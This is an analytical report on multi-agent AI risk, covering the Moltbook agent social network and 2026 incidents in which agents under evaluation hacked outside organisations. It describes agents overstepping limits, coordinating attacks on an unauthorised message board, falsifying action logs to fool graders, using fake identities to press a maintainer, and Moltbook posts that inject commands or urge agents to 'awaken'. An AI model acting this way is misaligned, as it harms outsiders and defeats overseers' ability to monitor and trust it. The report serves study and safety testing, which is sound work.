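An agent can outlast its operator without resisting shutdown. *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that an agent able to buy what it needs could keep running after its operator loses interest or disappears. If it runs on decentralised infrastructure, it may be unclear who should step in. *Sovereign Agents* (2026) argues that responsibility is spread across technical layers in ways that undermine ordinary oversight. The person who started the agent, the people who run the network and the developer of the model can each say the others are responsible.

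Hayum recommends testing sovereign agents in secure environments, tightening identity checks and payment systems, holding people liable for the agents they release, and leading international efforts to limit the publication of model weights. Liability works best while someone can still find the person responsible. Limits on publishing weights would not affect models that people have already downloaded, and they would restrict researchers and small firms that rely on open models.

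### Diversity and circuit breakers

Diversity in models and services makes agents less likely to fail together, and circuit breakers stop a failure before it spreads. Other industries have long used both to limit system-wide failures, so people can use agents without having to accept cascading failures.

The formula at the start of this section shows how much using different models can help. If the 10,000 agents all use one model and their failures have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of daily failures is 315. If the agents are split equally among four models whose failures are unrelated, it falls to 158. But if failures of agents on different models have a correlation of 0.05, it falls only to about 249. The similar errors that Kim and colleagues found therefore reduce the benefit of using different models but don't eliminate it.

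Using different models also has drawbacks. A company with four models must test and secure all four, and an attacker may need to compromise only one. Agents trained on different rules can get in each other's way, like the two drivers who moved to opposite sides of the road for an ambulance. Each firm also has a reason to choose the model that is best for its own work, which may be the one other firms use, as in the hiring example. Releasing updates in stages has fewer drawbacks. If a developer first updates 1 per cent of 10,000 agents, a fault that appears before the rest receive the update affects only 100.

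Stock exchanges offer the best evidence for circuit breakers. According to US regulators, a five-second pause in trading of an important futures contract during the 2010 flash crash relieved some of the selling pressure, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. But a badly designed breaker can fail. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after a 7 per cent fall. The market closed early twice in the first week, and regulators suspended the rule. Some analysts think traders rushed to sell before trading stopped. Trading agents could do so faster.

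A stock exchange can halt trading because every order passes through it, but no single company controls all the e-mail, payment and cloud services that agents use. A circuit breaker at one firm may therefore send agents to another, as in the imagined outage of 2028. Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also do harm, for example if it has cancelled an insurance policy but not yet bought the new one.

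Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes stability among multiple agents and the ability to interrupt them in its ten principles for managing agents' risks. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, has said that "credible points of intervention" must come before regulation, as The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* reports. Many of the systems that agents use do not yet have such points. The Alan Turing Institute's report calls the AI "kill switch" a metaphor rather than proven engineering, and says that scientists have yet to establish whether deployed systems can be shut down safely.

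## What did agents do on a social network of their own?

Moltbook is a Reddit-like discussion site where only AI agents are meant to post. It opened at the end of January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called "submolts" while their owners watch. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Screenshots of agents debating their own consciousness and founding a lobster-themed religion spread worldwide, and Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

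The security company Wiz then found that anyone could read Moltbook's database, which held the access keys of about 1.5 million agents. According to the database, these agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each. The site went offline for about 44 hours in early February. On 10 March Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr. A Meta spokesperson praised their "always-on directory" for connecting agents, as Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) reports.

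Agents on Moltbook typically run on OpenClaw, the open-source agent with the marketplace for skills, and their owners install Moltbook as a skill. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the skill works. The skill tells the agent to add Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a list of tasks it repeats on a schedule. At each visit, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. It reads the feed and may comment or post, all through a programming interface and without anyone's approval. Zerhoudi and colleagues give the interval between visits as 30 minutes, while Li, whose data end a month earlier, gives it as at least four hours.

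Moltbook's operators could therefore change what thousands of agents did by editing one file. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the site's instructions and found six changes. Content filters and posting limits changed the agents' behaviour immediately. Agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until the operators made it a step in the checklist.

### Why researchers were interested

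Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* that most earlier studies of agent societies used fewer than 50 agents in closed simulations. Moltbook had tens of thousands of agents, set up by people who had never met, and it involved real cryptocurrency and real attackers. Researchers could download almost everything the agents wrote, and they treated the site as a natural experiment, meaning one they had not set up themselves. But nobody had assigned the agents to different conditions or knew for certain which posts came from agents.

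### A society, or the look of one?

In *Agents in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Mei and colleagues studied 27,269 agents over nine days. They used keyword searches to count about 100,000 mentions of governance and nearly as many of economic matters, and they found 50 submolts devoted to religion. They concluded that the agents had developed social institutions within three to five days. But keyword counts can't show whether the agents actually governed anything. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether the agents shared beliefs or reproduced patterns from their training data.

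The same researchers found little conversation among the agents. Of the pairs that interacted, only 4.1 per cent did so in both directions, and 88.8 per cent of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. Nearly half the submolts went silent within an hour of their creation. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1.3 million posts made over 40 days. Of the authors, 91.4 per cent never returned to a discussion they had started, and 3.3 per cent of interactions were mutual, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that agents barely adapted to feedback or to one another, and that none had a lasting influence.

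Incomplete data may explain some of this. Zhang and colleagues found no discussion more than four levels deep. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, collected six times as many comments from nearly the same period and found a discussion 31 levels deep. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that Moltbook's interface does not deliver long discussions in full, and missing replies make agents look less responsive than they were. The gap between 3.3 and 22 per cent is probably too large for missing replies to explain fully.

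The checklist probably explains more. An agent following a fixed list of steps has little reason to reopen yesterday's discussion unless that is one of the steps. Zerhoudi and colleagues think the instructions caused much of the emptiness, because the agents' behaviour changed when the instructions did. Their results describe agents on one schedule with one checklist, so they do not show that agents are incapable of sustained exchange.

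### Risky instructions and a flood of spam

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, searched 39,026 posts for language that urges action, such as "run", "must" and "how to", and found it in 7,173 (18.4 per cent). The search measured wording rather than danger, so "we should be kinder to each other" counts as much as a request to run unknown code. Posts that urged action also drew a larger share of warnings in the comments, which Manik and Wang interpret as agents starting to enforce norms. A simpler explanation is that such posts give a cautious model more to warn about. The researchers had no data on whether any agent followed the instructions.

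*When Agents Talk*, a study by 10a Labs, used a language model to sort 228,684 posts by the harm they might do. The model flagged 18.28 per cent, which matches Manik and Wang's figure only by coincidence. It labelled most of the flagged posts manipulative, the category where human reviewers most often disagreed with it. It labelled only 1.48 per cent of all posts malicious. Some of these asked agents for their access keys or urged them to install untrusted skills. Others offered free access to a powerful model through a stranger's server, which could then read everything the agent sent.

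10a Labs grouped the malicious posts into 74 classes based on similar content, so 74 is not a count of distinct attack techniques. The largest class, a scam involving trading signals, came from just two accounts.

The most dramatic burst of activity was ordinary spam. On 31 January an account called Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts in a single minute, nearly all with the same slogan about trading votes. It and a similarly named account published 7,179 posts that day, including some that imitated hidden system messages to make agents upvote and follow. 10a Labs thinks one person probably controlled both accounts. If the model flagged all 7,179 posts, they made up about a sixth of everything it classed as harmful on the site.

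Li found the same concentration in the comments. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments he had collected up to 5 February, almost all of them on that one day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, which suggests a script working through a list. Their share then fell to 0.5 per cent. A researcher who sampled only that day would have formed a very different idea of how agents behave.

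### Who was posting?

Li tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting on their own from those prompted by people. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while one that posts when a person tells it to should post irregularly. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give a ratio of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Li classed accounts with ratios below 0.5 as autonomous and those with ratios above 1 as influenced by people.

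Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were classified as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as unclear. The other 82 per cent of accounts had too few posts to classify.

The method can mistake an independent agent for a steered one. Suppose an agent visits every four hours and posts at random with probability p on each visit. Its ratio is √(1 − p). If it posts on one visit in five, the ratio is 0.89 and Li's method classifies the agent as unclear. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three visits in four. If nine gaps between an agent's posts are four hours each, and the tenth is two days because its owner switched the computer off, the ratio rises to about 1.6 and the agent counts as human-influenced. The method can also make the opposite mistake, because a person can schedule a script to post every four hours.

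Li did not know for certain who wrote any account's posts, so he used the shutdown to check whether irregular timing was a sign of human steering. When Moltbook reopened, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall, which Li takes as confirmation that people were steering them. But he also reports an unusually high share of accounts with regular timing in the first three days, and attributes it to autonomous agents returning before human operators. These two explanations contradict each other. Also, an owner who reconnected an agent early was paying attention but did not necessarily write its posts.

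Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, including the religion and the manifestos against humanity, to the first account that posted about each. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous. Most of the themes faded after the shutdown, which Li attributes to people no longer promoting them. But fading is weak evidence that a person was behind a theme, because the phrase "my human", which Moltbook's own instructions had suggested to agents, faded more than the religion did.

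Evidence other than timing also points to human involvement. The news site 404 Media found that the exposed database let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

Zhang and colleagues looked for human involvement in two other ways. Activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people were prompting their agents, though it may only mean that many owners had their computers on then. The researchers also searched for accounts with matching names, the same active hours or duplicate text, and found such signs in 13.7 per cent of agents. One operation posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times under 136 names. These signs can reveal that accounts share an owner, but not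 whether the owner wrote a particular post.

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) placed 13 of their own agents on Moltbook for a week. The agents differed in their personality files, models or operating rules. The personality file had the largest effect on how much an agent wrote. An agent told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per contribution, while one told to explain things averaged 261. Agents with the default personality averaged 92 to 216 words, depending on the model. Each setting had only one agent, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences.

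These agents ran on a schedule, but a few paragraphs written by their owner largely determined how they sounded. An agent can therefore post unprompted and still say what a person set it up to say. Humans clearly steered many Moltbook accounts, but nobody has a reliable figure, and any figure would depend on whether writing the personality file counts as steering.

The dispute matters most for claims about what agents do by themselves. Manik and Wang interpret warnings as agents' norms, but they treated every author as an agent, so people may have written some of those warnings. 10a Labs did not settle whether people or agents wrote the posts, reasoning that a malicious post endangers the agents that read it whoever wrote it.

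### Leaked passwords and polite replies

Agents on Moltbook published secrets. Brach and colleagues used software to remove private data from their collection of 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments. The software found 48 access keys, 140 apparent passwords and 7 apparent seed phrases, the lists of words that give control of a cryptocurrency wallet. Zhang and colleagues searched a smaller collection for more kinds of key and found 572 matches. A match may be an invented example rather than a working key, so neither count is the number of break-ins.

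A tester could give one agent a fake password and check whether the agent reveals it. That would measure the agent's carelessness, but not how many strangers will ask for the password or how quickly they will find it. Zhang and colleagues found 25,376 possible security problems on Moltbook, and one account was responsible for more than 8,000 of them. They suspect that some owners were running automated tools to collect other agents' secrets.

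The site also exposed agents to manipulation through ordinary conversation. Some posts urged agents to "awaken" and break free of their rules, and presented this as philosophy. Zhang and colleagues classified the responses to posts that their software had flagged as attacks, and found that 17.0 per cent discussed the ideas, 7.5 per cent warned or objected, and 4.9 per cent complied. A thoughtful reply to a philosophical post would pass most tests of a single agent, but on a site that ranks posts by the attention they get, it can help the post reach more agents, including some that will comply.

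How often agents rewarded manipulation is uncertain, because some of the votes that seemed to reward it were probably fraudulent. Zhang and colleagues report that attack posts averaged 309 points, compared with 51 for normal posts. But the four highest-scoring posts received more than half of the attack posts' points, and without them the average would be at most about 136. Three of those four came from accounts in the group that Li suspects of running scripts. The top post had 730,718 points, about 27 times the number of agents in the data, and another post on the site explained how to cheat the voting system.

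Attitudes can also build up across many posts. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, used a language model to label generalisations about people in 1.08 million posts. Between 40 and 46 per cent of these generalisations were negative, and they most often described humans as slow or unreliable. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, counted 21 posts in favour of humans for every one against. Both can be true, because an agent can be friendly towards people and still describe them as incompetent. Xu and colleagues argue that tests of isolated answers miss how such claims circulate, since other agents can read a post, repeat it and store it in memory. They did not measure whether reading these posts made agents less willing to accept human supervision.

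### Would training on Moltbook damage a model?

Developers train new models partly on text from the web, so agents' posts could affect later models that never visited the site. Brach and colleagues tested this by training an existing model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on the posts in their collection. They then gave it TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Before the extra training, the model chose the true answer 36.6 per cent of the time. They repeated the experiment with an equal number of Reddit posts.

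| Strength of the extra training | After Moltbook posts | After Reddit posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 23.1% | 20.9% |
| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| High | 18.7% | 21.4% |

Most of the damage seems to come from training on social media posts of any kind. Without the Reddit comparison, the fall from 36.6 to 18.7 per cent would have looked like proof that text from agents is especially harmful. Training on Moltbook posts did somewhat more harm than training on Reddit posts at the highest strength and somewhat less at the lowest. A second test, in which another model scored the answers for signs of harmful attitudes, did not show Moltbook to be worse either.

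The experiment used one model and matched the two collections by number of posts rather than amount of text, so it could have missed a small difference between them. Brach and colleagues recommend that developers treat text from agent platforms much like other unfiltered social media, but also check it for leaked passwords and keys before training on it.

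## What did the incidents of 2026 show about testing?

On Moltbook, researchers often could not tell whether an agent or a person had written a post. There is much less doubt about who acted in four incidents that came to light between July and September 2026, because the organisations involved kept records of what their agents did. In each case, agents at an AI company or at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against outsiders who had no part in the work.

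| Incident | Setting | Safeguards missing | Who noticed, and when | Documented harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI's internal test of hacking skill | Misuse filters, customers' system prompt, automatic review, monitoring of reasoning | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Code run on 41 servers; credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories taken |
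| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic's tests of hacking skill | Misuse filters and the usual monitoring | Anthropic, on 24 July | Credentials taken; access to several hundred database rows; malicious software run on 15 systems |
| Open-source project and others, 25–28 July | AISI's test of hacking skill | Developers' misuse filters | AISI, on 28 July | No lasting harm found |
| Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | Internal evaluation, by OpenAI's account | The usual safeguards of public models | OpenAI, by 12 August | Non-public statistics and file names read; no evidence of access to patient records |

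### How 1,200 isolated agents came to work together

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while working on a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model drove most of the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

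OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated what the agents did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

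Most of these agents were stuck. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to produce the answers by cheating, but assumed that the automatic grader would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack as an attempt to get test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the grader worked. The grader did not check how agents obtained their answers, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

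The agents also influenced one another. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. A test of that agent alone might have counted its objection as a success. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90 per cent soon took part, though some agents refused and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. These agents had already found a board full of advice on cheating, so the figure does not show how many agents in general would join an attack.

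OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they got into Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that a security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face.

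OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but staff received the 27 June alert and let the run continue.

OpenAI invited the outside investigators and did not pay them. They spent six days on its premises. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

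### Six runs out of 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into an outside organisation's systems. The models had safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions.

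In the exercise, each agent had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that the agent had no internet access. This was wrong because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

In four of the six runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

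The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's date was in 2026. The research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. It was the newest of the three, but Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three incidents that it did not design as a comparison.

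The models mistook real systems for part of a test, which made a real attack seem acceptable. This was the reverse of the usual problem with test awareness.

The earliest of these incidents took place in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed anything.

### A maintainer who refused

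AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, as was standard in its tests of hacking ability. It tested seven models in 122 runs, and in ten of those runs it found 19 actions that went beyond what the test allowed. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

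In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Like Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer had to deal with an agent they had never agreed to work with. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being careful.

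Some of the tasks contained a mistake that made them look impossible to solve within the rules. This cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI also had not told the agents to leave real people and systems alone. In its separate simulation with GPT-6 Astra, a more explicit limit almost eliminated attacks on outside targets, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of this behaviour.

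AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, since nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the agents' actions.

### A question about medical spending

The agents in the other three incidents were working on hacking exercises, but in the Medicare incident, OpenAI had asked an agent to research spending on medicine. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents released on 23 November, reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body.

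The stage of development at which this happened is not entirely clear. OpenAI told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that it happened during an evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak* quotes Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, as saying that its models had accessed government sites during "internal training and evaluation". Neither description suggests that a customer was using the agent.

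OpenAI found the breach by 12 August, eight weeks after it happened, while reviewing old training and test runs. It then waited four weeks before e-mailing a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The message took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's e-mail.

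The known damage is small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The agent also read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's own review concluded that the agent saw no patient records, and the government has begun a forensic investigation.

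### Did the agents go "rogue"?

In September 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It calls the attack "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of one way people could lose control of AI. No person had directed the individual steps. The agents had communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart, and had tried to hide their cheating.

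An investigation by Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents they studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records contained small falsified parts. The agents falsified the records to fool the automatic grader rather than people, but people who investigate an incident rely on the same records.

The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It rightly points out that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones, though the attack does not prove that they couldn't. The agents were trying to pass a test, often got in one another's way, and ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off.

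Anthropic saw no evidence in its six runs of a model pursuing a goal of its own. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack there told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Headlines such as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* suggest something more deliberate. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) argues that "rogue" is a misleading anthropomorphism that attracts clicks and obscures more important issues. Willison describes the AISI incident without the word, writing that the institute "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off.

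That wording puts the responsibility on the people who set up the test. Anthropic likewise considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as people intend). Anthropic's case is fairly strong because the agents had false information about where they were, but it is weaker for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real.

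Human error explains less of the other incidents. OpenAI set impossible tasks and left its monitors off, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack although they recognised it was unethical and outside their task. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the attack as much a failure of alignment as of security. The Medicare agent was not instructed to attack anything.

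"Rogue" is therefore a poor word for these agents, since they were pursuing goals that people had given them. But an agent can do harm by pursuing such a goal too far. Blaming the set-up should also give little reassurance to people who use released agents, because customers make mistakes too. PocketOS, for example, left a powerful token where an agent could find it.

OpenAI's conduct does not fit well with some commentators' suspicion, reported by Pinsent Masons, that the companies were staging a publicity stunt to show off their models. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, though a company looking for publicity would have had little reason to keep it quiet.

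### Did testing work?

A more favourable view is that the tests worked. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, writes that the behaviour appeared "precisely because someone was watching, which is the point of testing". It is better for AISI than for a customer to discover that Mythos 5 will invent people to get its code approved. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have changed how they run their tests as a result.

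Of the three organizations, only AISI caught its agents within days. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the monitors that could have watched the agents were off, and the companies found out through a late alert and searches of old records. The tests were designed to measure how well a model could hack. They also showed whether it would stay within its limits, but only because the barriers around the tests failed or, at AISI, because the agents had open internet access.

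The tests also harmed outsiders who had not agreed to take part. These included Hugging Face, in OpenAI's test, and the security company that ran Mythos 5's software. According to Information Age, Meta reported a similar incident in August, in which one of its models hacked another company during a test after a misconfiguration gave it internet access.

The tests did not always come before release either. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both that attack and the AISI incident. OpenAI sells models from the same family with more safeguards, so the customer's version might behave differently.

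### Why the incidents give no failure rate

The incidents showed that an agent with safety training may attack an outside organisation without being instructed to, and may continue after recognising that the target is real. Relying on a model to notice and respect every boundary has failed more than once.

The incidents are less informative about how often a released agent would attack infrastructure. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Giving the model the instructions and harness that ChatGPT uses could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI's summary gives no absolute rate. If a model without those safeguards attacked in 10 per cent of runs, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 1,000 attacks in a million runs. But few customers set tasks like those in ExploitGym, so the number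 in ordinary use could be far lower.

Rates calculated from the published counts are not directly comparable. AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004 per cent. The first rate is more than 1,900 times the second, although Mythos 5 was involved in both. AISI had opened the internet to its agents and counted any action outside the test's limits, whereas Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, and most of its runs may have had no route to one.

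Even within AISI's tests, the rate of unauthorised actions varied by model. They occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Four of Anthropic's six cases likewise came from one badly chosen company name. Rerunning that exercise 100 times might have added many cases without revealing a new problem.

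The number of failures is also uncertain. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, but only a few of these incidents are public in any detail. We know whether the intrusion was noticed at only four of the breached organisations. Hugging Face noticed it, but Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests, but that is weak evidence that it is rare if most victims do not notice.

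At least one similar case comes from ordinary use. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and used it to remove a stranger from the list. This shows that an agent can break into a system while doing a harmless errand, but nobody knows how many other agents did similar errands without doing so.

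METR wants independent investigators to find out what causes such incidents. The Decoder reports that these investigators would determine which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Their findings could show the conditions in which an agent is likely to fail, but not how often those conditions occur among customers.

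Measuring a failure rate for ordinary use would require a representative sample of customers' tasks and a reliable way to recognise failures in them. This could be expensive, since OpenAI says it is spending more than 500,000 dollars a day to have its models search around 50 petabytes of its own records. Anthropic studied real Claude Code sessions, which are closer to ordinary use, but measured harm only among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged.

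## Could better tests before release find these risks?

Before release, a developer has no customer tasks to sample. It can simulate customers with software, invite people to attack the agent, or let a few real customers use it early. The table compares four such methods.

| Method | What it can find | Main cost | How far results carry over to real use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated people and tools | Failures that develop during a conversation | Computing time, and people to check the grading | Only as far as the simulated users behave like real ones |
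| Simulated markets or societies | Effects of many agents on prices, queues or one another | Many repeated runs with many agents | To populations with similar models, rules and incentives |
| Live red teaming | Unexpected weaknesses in a working set-up | Skilled people's time, and possible harm to outsiders | It shows that a failure can happen, but not how often |
| Staged release | Failures in ordinary work | Harm to early users and the people they deal with | Well to similar users, poorly to harms that depend on numbers |

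### A model plays the patient

A user who wants something dangerous may not say so in the first message. *HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests whole conversations, in a sandbox where GPT-4o plays the user, imitates the agent's tools and grades the result. The agent cannot see the user's goal, so it has to judge from the conversation whether a request is safe. In one scenario, a simulated patient asks a healthcare agent for a controlled drug, and the agent prescribes it without checking anything.

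The researchers wrote 21 of the 132 scenarios themselves and had GPT-4o adapt the other 111 from earlier datasets, then checked them. The scenarios cover seven domains, including healthcare, finance, law and education. Some simulated users have bad intentions, while others just give vague instructions. The grader answers yes or no to five kinds of risk:

- a harm listed in advance for that scenario
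- unsafe operation of tools and systems
- harmful content, such as hate speech
- harm to society, such as propaganda or unfair market practices
- violations of law or rights, such as a breach of privacy

A simulation counts as risky if the answer to any of these is yes. Of more than 8,000 simulations, 62 per cent were risky. The rates for the twelve main models ranged from 49 to 71 per cent. Two early reasoning models had lower rates, 47 per cent for OpenAI's o1 and 35 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. All of these models are now old. The researchers also chose scenarios likely to cause trouble, so the 62 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often agents fail in ordinary work.

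Comparing single messages with conversations is more useful today. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo both ways, using scenarios based on three collections of jailbreaks. Conversations revealed more risks for the two older collections, up to three times as many in one case, but not for the newest. The researchers suspect that GPT-4-turbo's training had already covered the older attacks. If so, the model would look safe when tested on a fixed list of them, but a simulated attacker can change tactics. Conversations can also make an agent look safer, because well-meaning users sometimes prevented a mistake by supplying a missing fact.

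People who reviewed samples of 100 simulations judged the simulated users believable in 92 per cent and the tools free of critical errors in 94 per cent, and the grader was right about 90 per cent of the time. If these three kinds of error occur independently, about 78 per cent of simulations have none of them. The overall trends were similar when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user and grader.

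A grader that is right 90 per cent of the time is good enough when most runs fail, but not when failures are rare. If an agent fails once in 1,000 runs and the grader wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe runs, the grader will flag about 100 of those 1,000 runs. Somebody has to read all the flagged runs, though probably at most one is a real failure.

The simulated users are also language models, and they lack some human habits. In Anthropic's approval experiment, people became much less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on. A simulated user does not get tired. A designer can tell it to imitate a tired person, but that only tests for a weakness the designer already knows about. Zhou and colleagues themselves caution against concluding that simulated users can fully replace real ones.

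### Markets made of agents

A sandbox with one user and one agent cannot show how agents affect a market. Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft simulated an economy called Magentic Marketplace, in which customers' agents favoured the first offer so strongly that businesses gained more from responding quickly than from offering better quality.

A tester could find this habit without a market by showing one agent the same offers in different orders, but would need a market to measure how much of an advantage the habit gives to faster offers.

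Lee's 2026 pricing experiment gives an idea of how much simulation this testing can require. Testing 11 combinations of models took 176,000 pricing decisions, even with only four sellers in each market. Prices depended on which models were combined. Four Claude agents kept prices high, but a mix of all four companies' models did not. A developer that simulated only copies of its own agent could therefore misjudge the market its customers will enter.

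*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody has yet built a valid society of AI agents, in which agents would need their own objectives, shared rules, the freedom to decide for themselves, and lasting interactions in a large population. One simulation the paper reviews had 10,000 agents and reproduced political polarisation, but its agents had cooperative goals and its designers fixed the rules. Economic simulations give agents competing goals but are usually small. Richer simulations also make it harder to tell what caused a result.

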